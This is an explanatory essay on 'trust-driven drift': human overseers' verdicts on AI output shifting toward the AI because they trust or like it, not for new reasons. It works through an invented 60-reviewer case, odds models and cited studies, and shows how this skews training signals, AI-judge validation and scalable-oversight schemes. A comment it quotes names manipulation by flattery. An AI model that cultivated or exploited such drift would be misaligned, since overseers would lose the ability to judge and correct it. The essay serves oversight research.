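# When overseers' verdicts drift toward an AI because they trust it more, not because they understand more

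## Why a broad change in an overseer's verdicts is hard to interpret

Developers of AI systems rely on people, called *overseers*, to judge what those systems produce. An overseer reads an answer, a piece of code or a log of an AI's conduct and records a *verdict* on whether that item is acceptable. The developer uses these verdicts to train the system, correct it or decide whether to release it. Many overseers also use the systems they judge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers, including its own staff, and found that half regularly used Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI developer Anthropic.

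Overseers' verdicts can change over weeks of contact with an AI. If many change at once in the direction the AI favours, the overseers may have learned something about the items they are judging. They may also have come to trust or like the AI and started to side with it for no new reason. The record of verdicts can look the same in both cases.

### Sixty reviewers and an assistant

Suppose a company asks each of 60 reviewers to mark the same 120 pieces of an AI assistant's advice as acceptable or unacceptable. The advice covers eight topics, such as medication, household budgets and disputes with landlords, with 15 pieces on each. The company then randomly assigns 30 of the reviewers to work with the assistant for eight weeks and discuss only four of the eight topics with it. The other 30 do similar work without it. Then all 60 judge the same 120 pieces again.

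The eight weeks are the *exposure*, the period of contact with the AI between two rounds of verdicts. The 30 reviewers who had no contact are the *comparison group*. The company also knows the assistant's *leaning* on every item, meaning the side it favours, because staff put each item to the assistant many times and recorded the answers. It favours "acceptable" on 90 items and "unacceptable" on 30, with the same three-to-one split in the discussed and the undiscussed topics. A reviewer's *believed leaning* is the side she thinks the assistant favours, which may differ from its real leaning.

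| Share of verdicts that match the assistant's leaning | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed reviewers, four discussed topics | 60% | 72% |
| Exposed reviewers, four undiscussed topics | 60% | 68% |
| Comparison group, all eight topics | 60% | 61% |

Each group gave 3,600 verdicts per round, so the exposed group's matches rose from 2,160 to 2,520. Of the 360 extra matches, 144 were on topics that nobody had discussed with the assistant. A *broad shift* is a change that extends to undiscussed topics, as this one does.

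The comparison group rules out some ordinary explanations. Practice at the task, boredom on the second round or a story in the news would have moved both groups' verdicts, but the comparison group's moved by one point. So the eight weeks with the assistant had an effect, but the conversations included arguments, useful help and pleasant company, and any of these could have moved the verdicts.

One possibility is that reviewers learned a general principle. Suppose the assistant argued, while discussing medication, that good advice tells people when to stop and get help, and that a long list of warnings is no substitute. A reviewer thinks this over, agrees, and applies it to advice about landlords in the second round. This is a *reason-driven change*, one caused by considerations about the items that she has understood and accepted.

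Or trust rose. Another reviewer found that the assistant was right about her spreadsheets and owned up to its mistakes. She is unsure about an item on landlords, reckons that the assistant would pass it, and passes it. She has learned nothing about landlords. This is *deference*, which means adopting a view because the AI holds it and not because of reasons one has weighed. (Whether deference is ever justified is a separate matter; an adviser with a good record may deserve some.)

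A third reviewer enjoyed the eight weeks. He likes the assistant and is in a generous mood, so he accepts more items, without asking himself what the assistant would favour. This can still raise his agreement with it, because the assistant favours "acceptable" on 90 of the 120 items. Someone who accepted every item unread would match its leaning 75% of the time, more often than the exposed group did.

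*Trust-driven drift* occurs when overseers change their verdicts because they trust or like the AI more, without new reasons about the items. Both real groups and individual reviewers will probably show a mixture of this drift and changes based on new reasons. Somebody who trusts the assistant more may also listen more carefully when it offers a good argument.

### A good lesson spreads too

A change in reviewers' verdicts on topics they never discussed with the assistant doesn't show that the change came from trust. They may have learned a principle that applies beyond the examples that taught it, which is what teachers test for when they set exam questions on new material. If the reviewers had grasped a sound point about when advice should send people for help, we would expect their verdicts on landlords to change too, even if nobody had talked to the assistant about landlords.

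The direction of the change also does little to show whether the reviewers understand more or just trust the assistant more. They got the principle from the assistant, whose own leanings presumably fit it. Reviewers who apply the principle faithfully will therefore drift toward the assistant's side, even on topics they never discussed with it.

Trust can also be narrow. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, Lee and See use "functional specificity" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between the parts of a system. Someone whose trust has low specificity trusts or distrusts the system as a whole, so greater trust would affect her verdicts on every topic. Someone whose trust has high specificity may decide only that the assistant is good on medication. So the breadth of a shift doesn't prove whether the overseer was responding to reasons.

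Some made-up probabilities show why a broad shift is weak evidence of its cause. Suppose a learned principle would produce a broad shift 70% of the time and increased trust would produce one 80% of the time. An investigator who starts at even odds and then observes a broad shift should raise her probability that trust is the cause from 50% to only 53%, or 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7). To distinguish the two causes, she needs an observation that is likely under one and unlikely under the other.

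Knowing which pieces of advice are sound helps less than one might hope in interpreting a broad change in verdicts, even where an agreed answer exists. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of people who decide with AI advice, that users of a highly accurate system can perform well by accepting everything it suggests. If the assistant is right about most items, reviewers who copy it will give more accurate verdicts without getting better at spotting its errors.

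Something similar has happened on a small scale, with colleagues in the place of an AI. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 did not at first choose the lowest option, a chance below 50% within three months. Anthropic followed up with the five, one of whom had never answered the question directly. It then reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR noted that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, though it had no reason to think the pressure was strong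 here. The final answers can't show whether clarification or pressure changed them, because either could have produced the same answers.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

*Trust* here means the overseer's belief that the AI is reliable and well-intentioned. Acting on what the AI recommends is *reliance*, and people can have either one without the other. Lee and See put it in a line: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". They borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions turn into acts when circumstances allow. Circumstances often don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because she has no time to engage it, or because setting it up costs more effort than it saves. (Lee and See also separate the belief from the attitude that rests on it, a finer cut than the reviewers'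 case needs.)

Conversely, a person may have to rely on a system that he doesn't much trust, as Raees and Papangelis observe. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study that used interviews and think-aloud sessions with students, found a group in this position. The students trusted their instructors and teaching assistants more than AI, but relied on AI more because social barriers made the human experts harder to approach. The interviews provide little evidence of how common this pattern is, but they show that a low trust score doesn't guarantee independence from the AI.

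Suppose the company gives its 60 reviewers a trust questionnaire before and after, and trust rises in the exposed group. That would show that their attitude changed, but not that the change affected any verdicts. Rising agreement with the assistant wouldn't show that reviewers relied on it either, since a reviewer can reach the same verdict through her own reasoning.

Agreement can also cause trust. Raees and Papangelis note that people may place high trust in a system because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice properly. A reviewer persuaded by a good argument might agree with the assistant more often, and then come to trust it more because it so often agrees with her. Her trust and agreement would rise together, even though trust caused none of the change in her verdicts. We would therefore expect the two to be correlated across the 30 exposed reviewers whether trust or good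 arguments changed their verdicts.

The items on which reviewers agreed with the assistant from the start add a further complication. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people choose between AI advisers, cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. In the invented case, that would apply to 60% of the first-round verdicts. A count of changes misses these verdicts because they don't change, yet the reviewer may hold them afterwards on weaker grounds than before.

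### What oversight loses when verdicts lean one way

This difficulty matters because developers train models on overseers' verdicts. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, describes how models do tasks, human judges express preferences about the results, and those preferences become the training signal. It lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the possible sources of systematic error in that signal.

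Verdicts also serve as a check on the finished system, and increasingly on other automated checks. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, has people label a set of responses and then admits only the AI judges that agree closely enough with the human labels. The reviewers see an AI judge's suggested label before choosing their own. To limit *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence, they must select a label themselves rather than click "approve". If the reviewers' verdicts have drifted anyway, the AI judge with the same skew is the one that passes, and it then applies that skew to responses no person will read.

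Flaws in human judgement also affect both training and later review. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An AI that learns from such judgement will make mistakes that later human review is unlikely to catch, because training has favoured whatever looked right to human judges. If trust has made the exposed group among the 60 reviewers too easy on a certain kind of advice, training on their verdicts produces more of that advice, and the same people then approve it.

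Adding reviewers can help with random errors, but not with systematic ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) makes this distinction for debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. It models the human as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers, since a person asked the same question twice may answer differently. A procedure that consults H can overcome this noise by sampling enough answers. If H is systematically wrong about a question, more sampling returns the same wrong answer, so the procedure has to find different questions that avoid the fault.

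If reviewers would accept an item half the time, the acceptance rate among 30 independent reviewers will typically differ from 50% by about 9 percentage points (0.5/√30), and among 3,000 by about 0.9. If exposure makes every reviewer 10 points more likely to accept the item, hiring more reviewers still reduces the random variation, but the 10-point shift remains.

Majority voting can amplify the errors that drift introduces. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for research on human judges, cites Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority vote turns weakly good judgements into strong ones and makes weakly bad judgements worse. If 301 independent reviewers are each right about an item 55% of the time, the majority is right about 96% of the time. If each reviewer's accuracy falls to 45%, the majority is right about 4% of the time. The panel would look decisive in both cases.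 UK AISI suggests research on giving more weight to confident reviewers, which may help against noise. But if trust in the assistant also makes reviewers more confident, this would give the most weight to those who drifted furthest.

In a comment on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley lists tiredness, haste and manipulation among the causes of human error. He suggests that some causes produce mostly random mistakes, but that manipulation, for example by flattery, can produce very directed ones. Trust-driven drift is also directed, whether or not anybody intended it, because the overseer's verdicts move toward what the AI favours or what the overseer thinks it favours.

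Irving proposes to tolerate systematic error by assuming that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, without our knowing which ones, and requiring the debate to reach a conclusion that survives that many errors. Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked how anyone could verify ε when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that spending more on larger, more expert teams with more time can sometimes produce better answers. He conceded that his other suggestion, raising ε until progress stalls and then easing off, "isn't amazing".

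A broad shift weakens this approach in two ways. A more expert team is a poor standard for comparison if it has spent the same eight weeks with the same assistant. Moving to different questions helps only if some questions remain unaffected, but in the invented case the exposed reviewers' verdicts shifted by 12 points on the discussed topics and by 8 on the undiscussed ones. If that was drift, the company can't avoid it by switching topics. For comparison, it still has the first-round verdicts and 30 people who never worked with the assistant.

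## How trust, reasons and mood each change verdicts

To find out whether the exposed reviewers understood more or only trusted the assistant more, the company needs to know how each cause would change individual verdicts. A small model is enough to work this out. It starts with one reviewer, her opinion of the assistant, and one item.

### One change in trust, many changed verdicts

A reviewer reads some advice to a tenant and judges for herself that it has a 35% chance of being acceptable. As odds, that is 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. She also believes that the assistant favours "acceptable" here. The weight she should give this depends on r, her estimate of the chance that the assistant's view of an item is right.

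If the advice really is acceptable, the assistant favours it with probability r. If it isn't, the assistant favours it by mistake, with probability 1 − r. So its approval is r/(1 − r) times as likely for acceptable advice as for unacceptable advice. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, she combines this with her own view as follows:

- If she believes the AI favours the item, her final odds are her own odds × r/(1 − r).
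- If she believes the AI disfavours it, her final odds are her own odds ÷ r/(1 − r).

At r = 0.6 the multiplier is 1.5, which raises her odds from 0.54 to 0.81, a probability of about 45%, and she marks the advice unacceptable. After eight weeks she puts r at 0.8, so the multiplier is 4. This raises her odds from 0.54 to 2.15, or about 68%, and she marks the same advice acceptable. She has learned nothing about tenants in that time, and her own reading of the item is still 35%.

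The same thing happens to other items. If she accepts whatever she thinks more likely acceptable than not, she accepts a favoured item whenever her own probability is above 1 − r. That bar was 40% and is now 20%, so every favoured item with an own probability between 20% and 40% flips together. For items she believes the assistant disfavours, the bar rises from 60% to 80%, and those in between flip to "unacceptable". This is how one changed belief can move verdicts on medication, budgets and landlords at once. (If she trusts the assistant only on medication, she has a separate r for each topic, and just one of them has changed.)

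A modest rise in trust would be enough to produce the invented company's results. Suppose that reviewers know the assistant's leaning on each of the 60 undiscussed items, and that their own probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, whichever side the assistant favours. The share of verdicts that match its leaning is then r, so a rise in r from 0.60 to 0.68 would produce the whole shift from 60% to 68%.

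This calculation treats the AI's view as independent evidence, which it may not be. If confident legal phrasing impresses both the reviewer and the assistant, the assistant's approval partly repeats a mistake she has already made, and she should multiply her odds by less than r/(1 − r). If the assistant responds only to things she has already weighed, the right multiplier is 1. Long exposure probably makes this worse, because her "own" 35% may already include opinions she absorbed from the assistant.

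### Do people weigh a source like this?

Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, tested a more detailed model of the same family. In their first study, 145 British participants read short dialogues in which a character with no opinion on a government policy hears someone else's view of it. The sources ranged from a construction worker to the head of a policy research institute, and some normally supported one party. Participants judged how confident the character should now be. The researchers calculated predictions from each participant's ratings of the sources, without fitting any parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, average answers were always within 0.10 of the average prediction.

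That is a fairly good fit, but every dialogue started from "no idea", which the researchers set at 50%. The study therefore didn't test whether people apply the same multiplier to items when their starting views on them differ, and the joint flip depends on their doing so. Participants also judged what someone else ought to believe, which may be easier to do sensibly than updating their own opinions.

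Young and de‐Wit's main addition is bias. In their model, a fully biased source supports its side whatever the truth, so its support is no evidence. Bias matters here because trust includes a belief in good intentions as well as competence. Suppose a reviewer thinks that the assistant approves half of all items without looking, and is right 80% of the time on the rest. It would then approve 90% of acceptable items and 60% of unacceptable ones, so its approval would multiply her odds that an item is acceptable by only 1.5. If eight weeks of contact convince her that it always looks, that multiplier rises to 4. Its disapproval still divides her odds by 4, because she never thought it disapproved of anything without looking. Her verdicts would therefore drift only on items she thinks it favours.

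In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) proposed a different account, the *activation-integration model*. People first decide whether to use a piece of advice at all (activation) and only then decide how far to move their answer toward it (integration). In their experiments, over 1,100 crowdworkers did tasks such as naming the period of a painting or spotting sarcasm. Participants answered on a slider, saw advice and answered again. Everyone in a task got advice from the same pool, but some were told it came from an AI and others that it came from a person.

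When the label was "AI", participants changed their answers more often on paintings (52.3% of the time against 46.0%) and less often on sarcasm (34.0% against 39.8%). This matched their expectation that an AI would do better on paintings and people would do better on sarcasm. Among those who changed their answers, the label did not significantly affect the size of the change.

A regression across the four main tasks showed the same pattern. Belief in the source had a coefficient of 0.244 for activation and 0.001 for integration. The activation coefficient means that an increase of one standard deviation in that belief multiplies the odds of using the advice by about 1.28, so a person who used it half the time would then use it about 56% of the time.

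The two accounts would give different results in the tenant example. Under the odds model, every verdict on a favoured item with an own probability of 35% flips when r goes from 0.6 to 0.8. Under activation-integration, a reviewer either ignores the assistant and stays at 35% or uses its view and moves to, say, 68%, and greater trust makes the second more common. Out of 1,000 such verdicts, 500 might have been "acceptable" before and 560 after. Asking reviewers for a probability as well as a verdict would help show which account is more accurate, because the probabilities should form two clusters under activation-integration.

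The evidence for the 2022 model has gaps. When the researchers varied the advice's claimed accuracy, the effect of belief on activation was about zero at 65%, positive at 80% and negative at 95%. In a sample of 37 dermatologists, the effect wasn't statistically significant. Participants also saw the advice on each item, whereas the company's reviewers have to guess what the assistant would favour. For most purposes here, the difference between the accounts is small. In both, greater trust moves verdicts toward what reviewers believe the assistant favours, but the movement is less uniform under activation-integration.

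### What a learned principle does instead

Suppose the reviewer comes to agree that good advice tells people when to get help, and this raises her own probability for the tenant item from 35% to 59%. With r still at 0.6, her final probability is 68%. Greater trust produced the same number, so we can't tell from a single verdict whether her trust or her reasons changed, even if she also reports her confidence.

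A principle changes the reviewer's own odds only on items that have the relevant feature. Her odds rise for advice that tells the tenant when to see a lawyer, fall for advice that merely piles up warnings, and stay the same for advice about which budgeting app to use. These changes don't depend on which way she believes the assistant leans.

### What a good mood does

The reviewer who enjoyed his eight weeks and feels generous has a lower *acceptance threshold*, the amount of support he requires before accepting an output. His estimates of the items needn't change. If his threshold falls from 50% to 30% while r stays at 0.6, he will pass a favoured item when his own probability is above 22%, down from 40%, and a disfavoured item when it is above 39%, down from 60%. He therefore goes against the assistant more often on disfavoured items, whereas a reviewer whose trust has risen goes against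 it less often.

The result counts as trust-driven drift if the assistant's company caused the good mood, but not if sunny weather did.

The psychology behind this is known as mood as information. People often judge something by asking themselves how they feel about it, and they can mistake a feeling from elsewhere for a reaction to it. In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, Schwarz and Clore (1983) had 61 undergraduates describe a happy or a sad event and then rate their satisfaction with life. Those in a good mood reported more satisfaction. Some participants were told that the odd little room they sat in might make them feel low, and in that group sadness no longer lowered the ratings. In a second experiment, 84 people were interviewed on sunny or rainy days. Rain lowered their reported satisfaction, but not when the interviewer asked about the weather first.

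Neither remedy worked on people in a good mood. Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, suggests that happy people are less inclined to do the analysis needed to trace a feeling to its source. If so, telling a cheerful reviewer that his mood may come from the assistant might have little effect.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to verdicts on an AI's work. Schwarz cites a study that linked rainy weather to medical school admission interviews, which are a kind of accept-or-reject decision. But *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* describes experiments that changed people's moods and found little or no effect on their reports about work, health and personality. Job satisfaction may have been an exception, though with so many statistical tests that result could be due to chance. Mood can also have the opposite effect. *The Arithmetic of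 Emotion*, a review, mentions an experiment in which people rated funny film clips higher after an unpleasant film than after a pleasant one. It is therefore a reasonable first guess that a good mood lowers the threshold, and the company would want to check it.

Familiarity could produce a similar pattern without any change in mood. Schwarz reviews evidence that people like things more after repeated exposure and are more likely to judge a statement true when it is easy to read. After eight weeks, overseers may find the assistant's writing style easier to read. All 120 items are in that style, so familiarity could also raise acceptance across all of them, including advice that the assistant itself would mark unacceptable.

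### The same total from three causes

The table applies each cause separately to the 60 undiscussed items, under the same assumptions as before. The assistant favours 45 of these items and disfavours 15. The learned principle covers 20 of them, split in the same three-to-one ratio. The three causes are a rise in trust from 0.60 to 0.68, a fall in the acceptance threshold from 50% to 30%, and the learned principle, which raises agreement on the items it covers.

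| Share of verdicts that match the assistant's leaning | Before | More trust | Better mood | Learned principle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 60 undiscussed items | 60% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 45 items the assistant favours | 60% | 68% | 78% | 68% |
| 15 items it disfavours | 60% | 68% | 39% | 68% |
| 20 items the principle covers | 60% | 68% | 68% | 84% |
| 40 items it doesn't cover | 60% | 68% | 68% | 60% |

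So far the company has only the top row. It has to separate favoured from disfavoured items to identify mood, and it also has to separate items by whether the principle covers them, because the first split can't tell trust from a principle.

It also helps to know which side each reviewer thinks the assistant favours, so the company would have to ask before the second round. The useful items are those where a reviewer doesn't know which side the assistant favours or is wrong about it. Trust can only push her toward the side she *believes* the assistant favours, so when she is wrong, it pushes her away from the side the assistant actually favours.

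| Situation | Trust rises | Principle learned | Mood improves | Same prediction from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Believed favoured; principle supports the item | More accepted | More accepted | More accepted | All three |
| Believed favoured; principle doesn't apply | More accepted | No change | More accepted | Trust, mood |
| Believed disfavoured; principle counts against the item | Fewer accepted | Fewer accepted | More accepted | Trust, principle |
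| Believed disfavoured; principle doesn't apply | Fewer accepted | No change | More accepted | None |
| No believed leaning; principle doesn't apply | No change | No change | More accepted | Trust, principle |
| No believed leaning; principle supports the item | No change | More accepted | More accepted | Principle, mood |
| Believed disfavoured but really favoured; principle supports the item | Fewer accepted | More accepted | More accepted | Principle, mood |
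| The AI is later discredited | Changes reverse | Changes mostly remain | Changes remain while the mood does | Principle, mood |

The last row sets r to 0.5, which makes the multiplier 1 and gives the assistant's view no weight. The reviewer whose trust had risen goes back to her own 35% on the tenant item and rejects it. The reviewer who learned a principle is at 59% and still accepts it. The cheerful reviewer, whose threshold is 30%, accepts it at 35%.

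Real reactions to bad news about an AI are likely to be messier. A reviewer may start to doubt a principle because she got it from the assistant, and her mood may worsen if she liked the assistant. Trust can also fall below 0.5, where the AI's approval becomes a reason to reject. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, asked 99 people to rate how convincing a claim was, from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made it. A reliable source, such as a clinical nurse specialist, raised the rating by 1.84 points on average, and an unreliable one lowered it by 0.72. In a repeat with 79 other people, the changes were +2.23 and −1.73. A discredited AI's approval could therefore push verdicts below where they started, and some reviewers might reject sound advice because the AI had favoured it.

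### When good arguments raise trust

The columns of the table describe pure cases, but a persuasive assistant will tend to produce mixed ones. Collins and colleagues also measured how claims changed people's opinions of their source. Plausible claims raised a source's perceived reliability by 0.45 points out of 10 in one experiment and 0.51 in another. Implausible claims lowered it by 1.12 points in the first experiment, but their effect in the second was inconclusive.

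A model by Bovens and Hartmann shows how a good argument for one item can raise a reviewer's trust in an assistant, which can then shift her verdicts on other items. In the model, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one tosses a coin. Suppose the reviewer gives even odds that the assistant is reliable, and it approves an item she thinks has a 30% chance of being acceptable. A reliable source would approve with probability 0.3 and an unreliable one with probability 0.5, so her confidence that the assistant is reliable falls to 0.3/0.8, or about 38%. If a good argument then raises her estimate for the item to 80%, the same approval puts her confidence at 0.8/1.3, or about 62%.

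A coin-tosser is still right half the time, so the argument has raised her r from about 0.69 to about 0.81. On every other topic, her verdicts now flip on favoured items with an own probability between 19% and 31%. She has a reason for her new verdict on the first item but not for the others. An investigator who looked at those other items would correctly conclude from the pattern that trust had changed the verdicts, but would be wrong to conclude that the reviewer had learned nothing.

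Psychologists have long separated the effect of arguments from the effect of whoever makes them. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) distinguish a central route to persuasion, in which people think through the arguments, from a peripheral route, in which they respond to cues such as the speaker's expertise or appearance. People tend to take the peripheral route when they lack the motivation or ability to think about the issue. Collins and colleagues describe a classic study in which persuasion depended on the source when the issue had little personal relevance for the audience, and on the strength of the arguments when the relevance was high. A tired reviewer on her hundredth item is presumably closer to the low-relevance condition.

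The central and peripheral routes correspond poorly to reason-driven change and trust. A reviewer who carefully estimates the assistant's reliability and does the multiplication has thought hard, but she is still deferring. Trust can also affect careful thinking about the item itself. Collins and colleagues list several ways this can happen in the current version of the theory. For instance, when a message is ambiguous and the task matters, a source's expertise can influence what people think about the message. In the odds model, trust then changes the reviewer's "own" probability as well as r. She could give reasons for her verdict and sincerely believe them, though she would have found the same argument unconvincing from a stranger.

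A good mood can similarly interfere with how a reviewer weighs reasons. According to Schwarz, sad people are strongly persuaded by strong arguments and not by weak ones, while happy people are moderately persuaded by both. Instructing people to pay attention to the arguments can remove the difference. A cheerful reviewer may therefore adopt a poor principle from the assistant as readily as a sound one. He would apply it only to the items it covers, and he might keep it after the assistant was discredited. His verdicts would fit the column for a learned principle, even though he had never properly weighed the argument for it. To detect this, the company would have to find out whether a weak argument would have persuaded him just as well.

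## Evidence that trust and liking spread to unrelated judgements

If a reviewer comes to trust an assistant on spreadsheets, that trust will change her verdicts on landlords only if it carries over between subjects. Experiments can help show whether people have a single r in the odds model or a separate one for each topic.

### Good impressions of people

The oldest evidence concerns the *halo effect*, the tendency of a good impression in one respect to raise ratings in unrelated respects. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined army officers' ratings of their subordinates on qualities including physique, intelligence, leadership and character. Officers who rated a man highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on the others. Thorndike thought the correlations were too high and too uniform to reflect the men's actual qualities,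 and concluded that a general impression had influenced every rating.

Correlations between ratings can't settle whether liking spreads to unrelated judgements, because the qualities being rated may really go together to some degree. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, avoided this problem by showing students one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who spoke English with a foreign accent. He acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. The students also denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. If overseers are similar, asking them whether they judged an assistant leniently because they like it won't reveal much.

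However, the appeal of an accent is a matter of taste, so we can't show that the students were wrong. It would be more worrying if liking distorted judgements of competence when people could see the evidence for themselves.

### Political agreement and a meaningless task

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Epistemic spillovers* with American adults recruited online. Participants looked at coloured shapes and guessed whether each was a "blap". After each guess they saw someone else's guess and learned who was right. Between guesses, they agreed or disagreed with political statements and saw how the same person had answered.

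The other people, or sources, were really four computer programs, each shown as a photo of an animal. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%. Participants couldn't learn to recognise a blap, because the labels were random. All four sources agreed with the participant on about half of the shapes, so none could seem better at the task just by agreeing more.

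Participants then rated how competent each source was at the shape task, from 0 to 100. Next, for each of 120 more shapes, they chose which of two sources to hear from, expecting a bonus for good performance. Someone with no preference would choose each of the four sources 25% of the time. The table gives average results for the 97 people in the first experiment and the 101 in the second.

| Source | Rated competence, first / second experiment | Share of choices, first / second experiment |
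| --- | --- | --- |
| Like-minded, 80% accurate | 75 / 72 | 33% / 33% |
| Like-minded, 50% accurate | 69 / 67 | 30% / 27% |
| Unlike-minded, 80% accurate | 63 / 62 | 24% / 23% |
| Unlike-minded, 50% accurate | 56 / 58 | 13% / 18% |

In the first experiment, participants gave higher ratings to a source that shared their politics but performed at chance than to an accurate source that disagreed with them politically, and they consulted the like-minded source more. In the second, they again rated the like-minded source higher, but the difference in consultation was not statistically significant. On average, political agreement raised competence ratings about twice as much as greater accuracy on the shapes did, although only accuracy was relevant to the task. Agreement raised them by 12.5 points in the first experiment and 9.5 in the second, and accuracy by 6.5 and 4.5.

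The participants had enough evidence to do better. Each of them saw 20 guesses about shapes from each source. A source that is right 80% of the time is about 47 times as likely as a coin-tosser to get exactly 16 of 20 right, so anyone who kept a tally would have had little doubt. (Most people don't keep a tally, and there were four sources to keep track of.)

Like-minded sources also had more influence on participants' answers. Marks and colleagues estimated that perceived competence accounted for all of this extra influence, but for only about 40% of participants' greater tendency to consult these sources. People may therefore also prefer a like-minded source for reasons other than its supposed skill, much as the cheerful reviewer may favour the assistant without thinking it more reliable. These estimates are tentative because the researchers didn't vary perceived competence directly.

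These figures probably overstate the effect in the general population. Only participants who could tell which sources shared their politics went on to the second stage. This requirement excluded 57 of 154 people in the first experiment and 85 of 186 in the second, who were unlikely to be swayed by agreement they hadn't noticed.

A bigger difficulty for the company is that the effect ran from shared values to supposed competence. Its reviewers might move in the opposite direction, beginning to side with the assistant on what counts as acceptable advice after it proves good at spreadsheets. The experiments came closest to testing this when they asked participants how similar each source was to them. Greater accuracy on shapes raised that rating by 4 points out of 100 for like-minded sources in both experiments, but made no significant difference for unlike-minded ones. Competence therefore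 did little to make participants feel that they shared a source's outlook, although they might trust its political judgement without feeling similar to it.

### One AI, three tasks

The participants in those experiments thought they were dealing with people. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied what happens when people use a single AI for several tasks. Their 240 American participants looked for grammatical errors, planned a day's travel and answered questions about pictures, in random order. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

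Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants either answered for themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer alongside the AI's, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. They also gave an estimate at the start of each task, before seeing how the AI did on it.

A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3.0 points higher in the next, or 4.3 points in a simpler analysis. This looks like trust carrying over, but part of it may reflect lasting differences between people. Someone who generally trusts machines will tend to have a high belief both at the end of the first task and at the start of the second, even if she learned nothing about the second task from the first. Biswas and colleagues did find such differences. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation went with starting beliefs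 about 8 points higher.

When the researchers compared participants only with themselves, the estimated carry-over fell from 3.0 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This check may understate the carry-over because it uses only two transitions per person, and a participant who starts the second task with an unusually high estimate will tend to finish it with a high one too, which biases the result downward.

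The random order of the tasks allows a better test, because it made the AI's accuracy on the previous task independent of how trusting a participant was. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on that task raised the next starting belief by 0.09 points. Someone who came to travel planning from the picture questions would therefore start about 5 points higher than someone who came from grammar, after seeing an AI that was 60 points more accurate. So some trust probably did carry over, but not a lot. (The AI was always bad at grammar and good at pictures, so something else about those tasks might have contributed.)

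Participants revised their beliefs about half as fast as Bayes' rule would require, which may have limited the effect. Suppose a participant starts with an accuracy estimate of 60% and gives it the same weight as having seen six right answers out of ten. One more right answer should raise her estimate to 7/11, or about 64%. At half the rate, it rises to about 62%. Participants had little time to catch up in ten rounds, whereas the company's reviewers have eight weeks.

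Biswas and colleagues hold that a rational user would carry nothing over from one task to the next, since the system's accuracy may differ. But a system can succeed at different tasks for the same reasons, because the same model reads each question and the same developer trained and tested it. If an assistant got nine out of ten picture questions right, it seems reasonable to expect more of its travel plans than if it had got one right.

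How much an AI's accuracy on one task should raise the forecast for another depends on how closely the two abilities are correlated. If accuracy on the two tasks has a correlation of 0.3 across AI systems and varies equally widely on both, the best linear forecast for the second task rises by 3 points for every 10 points on the first, which is what the main analysis found. The real correlation may be higher or lower. It can't be measured from this experiment because the researchers chose the accuracies themselves, which participants had no way to know.

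Overseers whose trust spreads have not necessarily made an error. A reviewer may have good grounds to think that an assistant which handles spreadsheets well is also right about tenancy law. If she changes her verdicts for that reason, the change is still trust-driven drift. Her grounds get weaker as the questions move from fact to value, because skill with spreadsheets is presumably worse evidence of good judgement about how much risk a tenant should accept.

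### When one faulty aid lowers trust in the others

Researchers who study how people supervise machines distinguish *system-wide trust*, in which experience with one part of a system changes a person's trust in the rest, from *component-specific trust*, in which a person's trust in each part depends only on experience with that part.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people watched two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both into one estimate for the whole system. However, each aid made up half of that system. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Participants still largely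 treated the aids as a unit, even though information and feedback about the aids improved their overall performance.

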